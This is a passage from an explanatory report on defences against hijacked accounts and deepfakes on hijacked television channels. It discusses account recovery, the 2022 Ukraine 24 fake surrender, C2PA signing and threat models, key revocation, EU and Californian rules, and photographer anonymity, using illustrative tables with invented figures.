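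A delay works better the sooner the owner notices the alert. If an owner is equally likely to notice it in any given hour, and takes $m$ hours on average, the chance of noticing within a delay of $h$ hours is $1-e^{-h/m}$. The averages below are invented.

| Delay | Active owner (12 hours on average) | Neglected account (30 days on average) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 86% | 3% |
| 3 days | 99.8% | 10% |
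| 7 days | Over 99.9% | 21% |

A one-day wait already protects most active owners, and a longer one mainly delays people who are really locked out. Even a week does little to protect a neglected account.

A delay does the most harm to an owner whose account has already been stolen, because the thief can keep posting until it ends. If the thief has also changed the contact details, the thief receives the alert and can object to the recovery. The platform should therefore also send alerts to addresses that were on the account well before the dispute, and have a person review any objection instead of automatically refusing the recovery.

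Pausing an account's public posts while a recovery request is pending would limit what a thief could do. But then anyone could silence a rival by filing a false request, perhaps just before an election. A pause should therefore require some evidence that the requester owns the account, such as a request sent from a phone the owner used for years.

Platforms can also look for signs of a takeover. In March, Meta described an AI system that had stopped a takeover by connecting a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. But an owner who loses a phone on holiday and recovers the account may do all three, so these signs can justify a short delay or another question but are not enough to justify locking someone out.

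### The badge and the posts

The audience learns nothing from any of this. The simplest public signal would be to suspend the verification badge after an account recovery until the platform has repeated its original identity check. This would be much milder than a lockout because owners would keep access to their accounts. It could still hurt a shop whose customers use the badge to tell it from impostors, and if the new check took weeks, the platform would in effect be punishing the victims of theft.

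A missing badge is also easy to overlook. Few of the Obama White House account's 2.4 million followers would have noticed it in their feed. A short notice on each new post that someone had recently recovered the account would be much clearer. For private individuals, though, a stalker or fraudster could learn from the notice that the owner had been having security trouble. It would be reasonable to limit such notices to badged accounts and those with very large audiences, and to remove them after a successful identity check or a couple of weeks.

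After a confirmed hijacking, platforms usually delete the false posts, as Meta did on the Obama White House account. Deletion stops the posts from spreading further on the platform but does nothing about screenshots. Someone who sees a screenshot a month later can't tell whether the account ever published the post, or who controlled the account at the time. The Space Force would not disclose how long the propaganda had stayed on Bentivegna's account.

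A permanent entry on the account's profile, giving the hours when somebody else had control, would answer that question. Meta is better placed to write one than Nikon or Google would be for a camera, because its servers record logins and password changes. The entry would do the owner very little harm, except perhaps for some embarrassment. It would also make it harder for politicians to falsely blame hackers for posts they regret.

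Dormant accounts need a simpler safeguard. The Obama White House account is an archive, and nobody has a legitimate reason to post there in a hurry. Instagram could make such accounts read-only until a known representative of the institution asks, through a separate channel, to reopen them. An intruder who reset the password could not publish anything, and no locked-out owner would wait longer than before.

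## Deepfakes shown on hijacked television channels

People tend to trust a television channel because editors decide what goes on it. An intruder who gets into the channel's systems, or into those of a company that relays it, can bypass the editors while viewers still see the familiar logo. Intruders did this in Ukraine in March 2022 and to streaming viewers in several countries in December 2023, and both intrusions involved AI-generated video.

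### The false surrender on Ukraine 24

On 16 March 2022, in the third week of Russia's full-scale invasion, false text ran along the news ticker of the Ukrainian channel Ukraine 24. According to DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022), it urged Ukrainians to stop fighting and give up their weapons. It also claimed that President Volodymyr Zelensky had tried to take Donbas, failed and fled Kyiv.

A deepfake video of Zelensky with a similar message appeared on the website of the news outlet Segodnya. In the AI Incident Database's transcript, the fake Zelensky says goodbye and advises Ukraine's defenders to "lay down your arms and return to your families".

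Some news reports confused the ticker with the video. Newshub's *Deepfake of Volodymyr Zelesnky calling for Ukrainians to surrender* (2022) reported that the hacked channel had broadcast the deepfake. Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022) found only a written summary of it in the on-air ticker. Snopes' account is more likely, because Ukraine 24's statement, as reported by the Ukrainian media organisation IMI, mentions the ticker and the Segodnya website. Most television viewers therefore probably read about a surrender without seeing the deepfake.

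Ukraine 24 denied the message on Facebook. In a Telegram video, Zelensky called it a childish provocation and said the only soldiers he would invite to surrender were Russian. Petrenko (2022) reported both denials by 12:59 pm the same day in *"Zelenskyy surrender" statement appears on live TV, President reacts*. The denials probably came within hours of the false text, though it is unclear when that text first appeared.

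Fox News reported that the channel blamed "enemy hackers" and that a Ukrainian government communications centre blamed Russian hackers. The accusation is plausible, but it was made within hours, during a war, and nobody had claimed responsibility. The false messages also spread on VKontakte, a Russian social network, while Meta removed the video from its platforms.

### Why did it fail?

Internet users mocked the video, and the journalist Shayan Sardarizadeh ranked it among the worst deepfakes of all time (Fortune, 2022). No one appears to have measured how many Ukrainians believed the video or the ticker, even briefly, so the usual verdict that the fake failed rests on this ridicule and on expert opinion.

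On 2 March, two weeks before the hack, Ukraine's land forces had also warned their Facebook followers. They asked them to imagine seeing Zelensky announce a surrender on television, and told them it would be a deepfake. Hatmaker (2022) wrote in *Meta takes down deepfake of Ukraine's President Zelensky surrendering* that both the government and the social media companies appeared to have been prepared.

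John Scott-Railton, a researcher at Citizen Lab, told Fortune that the deepfake failed because it wasn't convincing and Zelensky could reply fast. He may well be right, but the warning, the poor quality and the quick reply all occurred together, so we can't tell from this one case how much each contributed.

A simple model shows why this matters for the next fake. Let $w$ be the share of viewers who remain open to persuasion despite the warnings, $q$ the share of those who find the fake convincing, and $r$ the share of those who still believe it after the reply. The share of viewers who end up believing it is

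$$b = w\,q\,r.$$

All the numbers below are invented. Each row gives the same result for the 2022 fake but a very different one if the circumstances change.

| What did most of the work | $w$ | $q$ | $r$ | Believers in 2022 | With a flawless fake | With the 2022 fake but no reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2% | 40% | 4% |
| Warnings | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2% | 2.5% | 4% |
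| Quick reply | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 2% | 4% | 40% |

The model treats the three factors as independent, which could overstate how well warnings work against flawless fakes. A warning may work partly by making people look for flaws, and they wouldn't find any in a flawless fake.

The ticker was text, with no badly animated face, so if television viewers rejected it too, poor video quality can't have been the reason. The message itself was also hard to believe, because it claimed that Zelensky had fled Kyiv when his office had released a video of him speaking there the day before. I can't say exactly how much each factor contributed, but the warning and the reply applied to both the ticker and the video.

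Officials can now rely on poor video quality less than on any other defence against deepfakes. *AI造假戰爭影片逼真 俄羅斯藉此動搖烏克蘭士氣* (2026), a report from Taiwan's Central News Agency (CNA), described in July how Russian AI videos about the war were becoming steadily more realistic. A month later, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels circulated deepfakes of two Ukrainian lawmakers calling for surrender. The videos drew about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to NewsGuard research cited in gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026), though view counts do not show how many people believed them. Their content resembled that of the 2022 fake, but nobody had to hijack a channel to show them.

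Warning people to disbelieve any surrender announced on television is safe only while the government has no intention of surrendering. If a president later announces a real ceasefire, soldiers who remember the warning will need another way to check the announcement.

### An AI newsreader on streaming television

On the evening of 10 December 2023, viewers in the United Arab Emirates lost their European channels. One was watching BBC News at about 10:30 pm when the picture froze and a message appeared in capital letters: "We have no choice but to hack to deliver this message to you." An AI-generated presenter then read a bulletin about Palestinian women and children in Israeli prisons, with graphic footage and a running count of Palestinian casualties. Khaleej Times' *Cyberattack disrupts TV services, rattles some residents with graphic content from Gaza* (2023) reported that another viewer,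 who had children in the room, found the same bulletin on every channel.

The intruders apparently broke into an unlicensed streaming service rather than the BBC. Its viewers used set-top boxes that, according to Bitdefender, gave unofficial access to channels from around the world. Obaidullah Kazmi, who founded a security company in Dubai, told Khaleej Times that someone had probably compromised the service's streaming servers. In Dark Reading's *Hacktivists Interrupt UAE TV Streams With a Message About Gaza* (2023), British security expert Ken Munro also doubted that the box itself was the source. An intrusion at the servers would explain why every channel changed at once.

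Two months later, Microsoft's *Iran surges cyber-enabled influence operations in support of Hamas* (2024) attributed the interruption to Cotton Sandstorm, a group it links to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The group had used the name "For Humanity" and published videos on Telegram that showed it breaking into three streaming services. Microsoft called this the first Iranian influence operation it had detected in which AI was a key component.

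The hackers' own videos are weak evidence of scale, since Microsoft warns in the same report that Iranian groups often exaggerate their attacks. But news outlets and viewers in the UAE, Canada and the UK reported interruptions that matched the hackers' claims. In October 2024, the FBI, the US Treasury and Israel's National Cyber Directorate issued a joint advisory on the group, also known as Emennet Pasargad. The group had hacked a US-based streaming company to spread propaganda, according to SecurityWeek's *US, Israel Describe Iranian Hackers’ Targeting of Olympics, Surveillance Cameras*.

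The hackers had announced the hack themselves, so nobody needed to deny that the bulletin came from the BBC. The box provider apologised to its subscribers and promised to investigate, but had not fixed the problem by Monday. One viewer called the experience "surreal and scary". The bulletin's effect on viewers' opinions is unknown, and the size of its audience is hard to estimate because people with illegal boxes have a good reason not to complain publicly. Khaleej Times identified the viewers it quoted only by their initials.

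### Where would the signature go?

If every television could check a broadcaster's signature, whether this exposed a hijacking would depend on where the false material entered. Other fakes only imitate a broadcaster. In April 2022, forgers made a fake BBC report, with the BBC's logo and watermark, that blamed Ukraine for a missile attack on a station in Donbas. They did not control any of the BBC's channels.

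| Where the false material enters | Example | What the television would find |
|---|---|---|
| Before the broadcaster signs | A hacked ticker | A valid signature that covers the false text |
| After the broadcaster signs | A hacked streaming service | A missing or invalid signature |
| Outside the broadcaster's channels | The fake BBC report | No signature from the BBC |

The ticker is the hardest part of a broadcast to authenticate. A channel adds it late in production, so a signature made in the camera can't cover it. If the channel signs the finished picture instead, it also signs whatever an intruder has typed into the ticker, much as the Nikon signed a frame from another source. The signing system would need a separate check on the text, such as requiring a second editor to approve any ticker that contains both "president" and "surrender".

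In principle, a signature would have worked much better against the streaming hack, since the intruders could not have signed their bulletin as the BBC. But the provider of an unlicensed box has little reason to install a validator, and its customers already knew they were watching a hack. A signature would be more useful against an intruder who replaced one item in an otherwise normal news programme.

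Live television also has no finished file to hash. The broadcaster would have to sign it in short pieces, each numbered and dated so that nobody could replay an old bulletin as live. With six-second pieces, a computer could easily produce the 14,400 signatures a channel would need each day. Deciding what the television should do when a signature is missing is harder. Blacking out the screen would let a technical fault, or an attacker who strips signatures, silence a channel during an emergency. A warning in the corner of the screen would be safer, though viewers would soon ignore it if faults were common.

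### Why signed video does not reach the television

In October 2026 the Asia-Pacific Broadcasting Union hosted the Media Provenance Summit in Tokyo. 小寺 (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*, a column on the Japanese news site ITmedia, explains that broadcasters need provenance "glass to glass", from the camera lens to the viewer's screen. They are a long way from this:

- Sony released the first camcorder that supports C2PA in 2025, but newsrooms still receive plenty of footage from other cameras.
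- Adobe Premiere supports C2PA, while the specialised programs that many newsrooms use for editing do not.
- The servers that store programmes and the encoders that prepare them for transmission must preserve the credential too.
- Japanese broadcasters cannot carry it on the broadcast signal.

Even if a broadcaster closed all the other gaps, the last would still prevent verification, because an ordinary television in Japan would receive the picture without its credential and have nothing to validate.

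Trials show that the chain can easily break earlier. In IBC's *Stamping Your Content* (2025), broadcasters started with footage that had Sony's credentials but could not preserve them through the whole process because of incompatible versions. They could still sign the footage again with their own tool. This produces a valid credential, but the viewer then has to trust the broadcaster about what happened before the new signature.

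Newer projects focus on video passing between news organisations. Sony and Reuters demonstrated a near-live workflow for signed video that covers editing, packaging and distribution (Priestley, 2026, *Sony, Reuters partner on 'world-first' near-live workflow integrating C2PA metadata and TAMS*). The news agency AFP and the software company Dalet are working on verifiable delivery of video to broadcasters, but they expect to finish a proof of concept only in early 2027 (久遠, 2026, *仏AFPとDalet、ニュース動画の来歴証明で提携 C2PA標準を配信ワークフローに統合へ*). An editor with a validator could use such a system to reject false footage before it airs. It would not have stopped either hijacking, because the intruders bypassed the editors.

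An AFP executive has also proposed watermarking all content, whether or not AI made it. A watermark can survive a broadcast that discards metadata, so a viewer might one day check a programme by pointing a phone at the screen. But a durable watermark must tolerate captions and logos on top of the picture, so it would probably also survive a false ticker. The phone would then confirm the source of the picture while the viewer read the intruder's text.

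Ukraine's public broadcaster, Suspilne, announced a beta test in July 2026 that lets readers of its website click a mark on a photo to see who published it and how it was edited. A BBC charity paid for two cameras that digitally sign their pictures, and the certificates name Suspilne as the publisher. Audio and video on the website are due to follow. The system should help readers check whether a photo came from Suspilne, but it does not protect the television signal.

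Common standards are also at an early stage. In November 2026, SMPTE, the professional body for film and television engineers, published a report on content authenticity that lists requirements and possible future standards (Priestley, 2026, *SMPTE publishes engineering report on content authenticity*).

### A second channel for the denial

Until televisions can check signatures, a hijacked broadcaster has to deny the false item on another service. Laura Ellis of the BBC told IBC that after the fake BBC report of 2022, "the only thing we could do was tweet denials". She meant this as a complaint, but a denial on another service worked for Ukraine 24.

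The denial worked because the intruders did not control the Facebook and Telegram accounts. A denial on the Segodnya website would have been useless, since the intruders had broken into that as well. A broadcaster should therefore choose a second channel for denials in advance, give it separate logins and recovery contacts, and tell viewers where to find it. It should also arrange for rival stations to read out a denial, because many people who watch the news on television will never see a post on Telegram.

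Zelensky's video reply from Kyiv was convincing partly because the fake looked so poor beside it, an advantage that would be weaker today. If both looked equally real, viewers would have to choose between them by source, and an intruder could also publish a false denial of a true announcement. A signed reply would help the journalists who pass it on, since they can run a validator even if their audience can't. But a president may be asleep, unreachable or not free to speak, so a government also needs other well-known officials who can issue the denial without waiting for him.

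## Threat models and laws that rely on provenance

C2PA anticipated several of the attacks on its system. Its Security Considerations, a companion to the technical specification, describes attackers who insert their own data between a camera's lens and its processor, abuse a company's signing software or photograph a television screen.

C2PA calls the document non-normative, so a company can ignore it and still comply with the specification. C2PA also declines to estimate how likely any attack is. Both caveats date from its first edition. Likelihood depends on the product, and C2PA can't know every one, but without estimates a newsroom can't tell whether to worry more about a thief in a data centre or a forger who breaks into his own phone.

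### Stolen keys and misused software

According to version 2.2 of the document, someone who steals a signing key can keep producing valid credentials until the certificate authority revokes the certificate and viewers' software receives notice of the revocation. If the certificate is a type that cannot be revoked, C2PA may have to remove the issuing authority from the trust list, which would invalidate everything signed with that authority's certificates.

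The countermeasures are mostly standard security practice. Companies should keep keys in secure hardware and use each key for one purpose.

An attacker can also misuse the signing software without copying the key. C2PA's example is a camera maker that doesn't check photographers' identities. An attacker adds a name to the data the camera signs, and viewers assume the maker verified it. To prevent this, the signing service should confirm that each request comes from a trusted source and reject any type of statement the product isn't supposed to sign.

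These checks would not have stopped the Nikon or Pixel forgeries. Horshack's Nikon produced only the kinds of statement it was designed to produce, and Buchanan's compromised phone passed Google's checks on the source of each request.

C2PA also excludes from its scope any attack that relies on bypassing the security of technology outside C2PA. Read literally, this excludes Buchanan's forgery, because he broke into Android. Yet the same document warns that intruders who control a system with permission to use a secure chip can have the chip sign false content. The exclusion makes sense for a flaw in a web browser, but not for one in a signing device.

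Parts of the document are out of date. It still says that C2PA sets no requirements for issuing signing keys, but the conformance programme now sets them. The document also describes how someone could replace a file's timestamp with a later one. C2PA identified this weakness, which Golaszewski and colleagues demonstrated, but did not fix it.

### Adam Shostack's critique

Adam Shostack, who wrote a widely used textbook on threat modelling, reviewed an earlier edition of C2PA's threat model in *C2PA Threat Modeling* on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He found it readable and reasonably complete, and praised C2PA for stating its assumptions, a practice he called "all too rare". But he couldn't tell how the experts had searched for threats, or whether they had used an established method.

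He also noticed that C2PA contradicted itself by assuming that attackers have no access to private keys, then listing a stolen key among the threats. Version 2.2 is clearer because it follows the assumption with a warning that attackers may try to obtain keys. A threat model can reasonably start by assuming that the key is secure, as long as it then explains what happens if the key is compromised.

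Several of Shostack's other requests concern what a signature reveals or proves about people:

- He wanted a discussion of non-repudiation, which prevents signers from later denying that they signed. Version 2.2 has an entry on it, but the entry mostly explains how viewers decide which certificates to trust.
- He asked whether confusion between two people called John Smith was in scope. Version 2.2 covers similar and identical names, and recommends showing the full chain of certificates.
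- He wanted C2PA to treat linkability, the ability to tell that one person took two photos, as a threat in its own right. Version 2.2 covers it only as a way of discovering who somebody is.

Version 2.2 also includes the simple system diagram that he had found missing, but it still lacks his most practical suggestion, a list of threats and required defences for each kind of product. A camera maker has to search through advice about databases and web pages to find what applies to cameras. A one-page list for cameras that included "check the source of every frame" might have led Nikon's engineers to think of multiple exposure.

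### Planning for a revocation

C2PA advises every organisation to plan for key compromise before it creates any signing keys. Suppose a company signs 1,000 images a day with a single key and takes seven days to discover that the key was stolen. Revoking the certificate from the date of the theft also invalidates 7,000 genuine images. If the company had divided the work equally among ten keys and the thief had taken one, revocation would have invalidated only 700.

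Short-lived certificates offer limited protection because an attacker can make the fakes in advance and sign them all in the few minutes before the certificate expires.

C2PA recommends that after a compromise, the certificate's owner promptly ask the certificate authority to revoke it and give the reason and the date of the compromise, but it sets no deadline in hours or days. It also recommends a plan for telling customers, partners and the public, because a revocation can confuse people who had nothing to do with the compromise. For example, a camera signs a photo, one company edits it, a second labels it and a third prepares it for publication. If the first company's certificate is revoked, viewers see three valid steps and one invalid one, and the two later companies have to explain a fault they didn't cause.

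The first company can sometimes return to the camera's version and redo the work. Otherwise, C2PA suggests leaving the file alone and explaining the problem to viewers. Old credentials may also remain in databases that match pictures by watermark or fingerprint, so someone who searches for the repaired picture could find the revoked record instead.

### What EU law now requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a machine-readable form, and organisations that use such systems must disclose deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest (Kovalchuk, 2026, *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*). Providers of systems already on the EU market had until 2 December to start marking output, under an amendment that Ball (2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting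 a Hidden Watermark*) identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes how to meet these duties. It is voluntary, but the Commission says 266 organisations, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed at least one of its two sections by 18 November. Providers that sign the code promise to add both a hidden watermark and digitally signed, timestamped metadata to most images, audio and video. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, says C2PA is the only technology that meets the criteria for the metadata.

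European law relies heavily on C2PA without naming it. The Code doesn't address revoking certificates or specifically require anyone to report a stolen key.

| | C2PA's Security Considerations | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Securing keys | Secure hardware, separate keys and little reuse | Confidential keys and secure use of certificates, with an exception for some local software |
| Reporting a compromise | Promptly, to the certificate authority | No specific duty |
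| Revoking credentials | As soon as the owner suspects a compromise | Not mentioned |
| Correcting errors | Re-sign genuine files where possible, or explain the problem | Remedy unlawful labelling without undue delay |

The exception for local software is understandable, because a company can't hide a key inside a program that runs on a user's computer. But if anybody can extract the key, a signature made with it is weak evidence of who made the file. The metadata should at least include a warning for validators that the key was poorly protected.

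Signatories must also test whether attackers can copy their marks onto other content or alter the marks to misrepresent where content came from. This covers part of the danger of reversal attacks. However, each company decides which attacks are plausible and whether to involve outside experts, and it can rely on its own tests until common benchmarks exist.

A company that replaces its watermark detector must ensure that the new one still recognises content marked earlier. This is sensible while the old mark is secure, but once forgers can copy it, the new detector will also accept forged marks. The Commission could solve this by letting companies report a compromised mark separately, with a warning that it no longer proves AI origin.

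The other rule lets users download a detection result with a digital signature, a timestamp and a hash of the file tested. This is much better evidence than a screenshot, because it shows which file the detector checked. But if the company later finds that the detector was wrong, the signed result will still verify. The Code has no procedure for withdrawing a result, so each one should include a link to its current status.

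Organisations that publish deepfakes must review well-founded reports of missing or wrong labels and remedy any breach of the disclosure rules. This may not help a photographer whose genuine picture carries an AI label. The law requires people to disclose fakes, so a false label on a real picture may not breach that duty.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act doesn't require ordinary cameras to mark their images, and its disclosure duty doesn't cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Forgers who put a camera credential on an AI image may be breaking other laws, but they are unlikely to label the image as AI-generated. Compliance will mainly improve the records of companies that don't intend to deceive anyone.

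### American guidance and California's law

In January 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partners in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom published joint guidance supporting Content Credentials. They recommended combining signed metadata with a watermark and a fingerprint, and cautioned that credentials alone would not solve the transparency problem. The guidance creates no legal duties.

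Fifteen months later, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, a paper co-written by NSA employee Edward Zieglar, warned that C2PA may mislead policymakers who rely on it too early. The paper doesn't represent the agency's position. Still, it is compatible with the guidance only if readers take the guidance as a reason to test credentials, and not yet as a reason to accept them as proof.

California's AI Transparency Act goes further than the EU rules because it also covers platforms and cameras. Generative AI services with more than a million monthly users must offer a free detection tool and put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio they generate. A 2025 amendment moved the start date to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. It also requires large platforms to show users available provenance data from 1 January 2027, and makers of new cameras and phones to offer a way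 to sign or otherwise mark what the devices capture from 2028.

The act requires a company to revoke a business's licence to its AI system within 96 hours of learning that the business has disabled the disclosures. It sets no similar deadline for revoking a compromised signing certificate, a strange omission in a law that will put credentials in front of millions of people. A platform could fulfil its duty to display provenance data with a validator that ignores revocation, and its users would then see forged credentials presented as genuine.

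### Do labels make the remaining forgeries more convincing?

Credentials can be useful even if some people forge them. The effort of finding a vulnerable camera or breaking into a phone deters casual forgers, at least until someone offers signing as a service. Credentials also help honest people, such as a photographer accused of using AI, who can produce the signed original as better evidence than a denial.

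The objection is that a forgery with a trusted label will fool more people than the same forgery without one. Let $b_0$ be the share of viewers who would believe a typical fake if credentials didn't exist. Once they do exist, let $b_1$ be the share who believe a fake with a credential, $b_2$ the share who believe one without, and $f$ the fraction of fakes that have one. Credentials reduce the average belief in fakes if

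$$f\,b_1 + (1-f)\,b_2 < b_0, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad f < \frac{b_0-b_2}{b_1-b_2}.$$

Suppose 20% of viewers would believe a fake if credentials were not in use, and 80% would believe a fake that carries a credential. These figures, like those in the table, are invented.

| How viewers treat a fake without a credential | $b_2$ | Credentials help if forgers credential fewer than |
|---|---|---|
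| Much more suspiciously than before | 10% | 14% of fakes |
| Slightly more suspiciously | 19% | 1.6% of fakes |
| Exactly as before | 20% | None |

The last row is the most important. If people trust credentials but don't become more suspicious when one is missing, every credentialed forgery makes matters worse. But most genuine photographs still lack credentials, so the suspicion that makes the system work against fakes would also fall on honest witnesses with older phones. The formula also treats all fakes as equally harmful.

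Experiments support parts of this argument. In a 2020 study, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues tested warnings on false news headlines, with 5,271 participants in one experiment and 1,568 in another. Putting warnings on some of the false headlines made people more likely to believe those without a warning. The effect disappeared, and even reversed slightly, when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified. This suggests that the EU's approach of marking only AI content could make unmarked fakes more believable, and it supports Google's preference for labelling real photographs too. But the researchers controlled the verified labels, so the study didn't test what happens when someone puts one on a false headline.

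In 2023, Kevin Feng and colleagues tested provenance information by showing social media posts to 595 people in the United States and Britain. The information often made people doubt deceptive pictures, especially when it revealed that somebody had combined several images. However, when the provenance record was incomplete or invalid, some people also stopped believing honest pictures. Photographers such as Nikon's customers, whose genuine pictures now have revoked credentials, may therefore be disbelieved too.

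Neither study showed people a forged photograph with a genuine camera's credential, so the central objection is plausible but unproven. Researchers could test it fairly simply by showing one group an AI image with no label and another group the same image with a valid camera credential, and asking whether they believe it is real. They could then tell both groups that it was fake and ask again later. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in belief from 20% to 25%, they would need about 1,100 people in each group.

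The EU tested its labels on users in several member states before publishing them. According to the European Commission, icons with a word such as "modified" were significantly clearer than those without. The Code therefore provides separate icons for generated and modified content, which should help people who would otherwise mistake a minor edit for a complete fabrication. The testers also asked users about trust, but the published account does not cover whether the icons made people more inclined to believe unlabelled pictures.

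### Should a signature identify the photographer?

The obvious way to deter forgers is to tie each signature to a person, which C2PA leaves to optional extensions. The World Privacy Forum found that some creators want their names permanently attached to their work to protect their rights, while others want to stay anonymous.

WITNESS, the human rights organisation, supports transparency about AI but has warned that provenance records can expose the people who make or check media. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes several fictional scenarios from a WITNESS report. In one, a documentary filmmaker installs editing software that asks for her name. By default, the software adds her account details to every file she exports, and the setting that turns this off is in an advanced menu she has never opened. She later tries to anonymously send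 a press freedom group a clip of managers confronting workers, but the file includes her name.

Leaving out people's names doesn't always keep them anonymous. In another scenario, a human rights organisation removes its staff's details from footage of war crimes but uses the same unusual software for work it publishes under its own name. A government compares the signatures and works out who filmed the footage. C2PA warns in its Security Considerations that a rare certificate can lead to "extreme human harm".

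A government could also require journalists to register their identities before their work could carry a credential. WITNESS points out that this would need no change to the C2PA specification. C2PA designed the system for voluntary use, but that offers little protection once a law or a major distributor requires it. The World Privacy Forum notes that C2PA's own study lists enforced suppression of speech among the possible harms.

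When the EU was drafting its Code, WITNESS (2026) asked it to limit personal data to what was strictly necessary or what the user had chosen to include. The final text comes close to this for the metadata that AI companies add. WITNESS also wanted the Code to explicitly allow companies to remove personal information from existing records. The Code's rule on preserving metadata has no such exception, though European data protection law still applies.

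Anonymity also conflicts with C2PA's advice on revocation. To limit the damage from a stolen key, a company should divide its signing among many keys. To hide individual photographers, it should have many people share each one. Suppose 5,000 photographers use the service in C2PA's example, which signs 1,000 images a day and takes a week to discover a theft, and that the company assigns them equally to its keys:

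| Number of keys | Genuine images lost if a thief takes one | Photographers who could have signed a given image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,000 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 700 | 500 |
| 100 | 70 | 50 |

With 100 keys, the theft of one does little damage, but a government looking for one photographer has only 50 people to investigate, and perhaps two or three in the right city.

Single-use certificates like Google's avoid this conflict where outsiders are concerned, but a photographer who fears a government must also consider whether that government could force the issuing company to help.

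When a photographer works with a news organisation, C2PA also suggests that the organisation remove the photographer's credential and sign the picture itself. This hides the source and gives viewers a name they may already trust. But the newsroom must keep the original credential somewhere safe in case someone disputes the picture, since it may be the only evidence that a camera took it.
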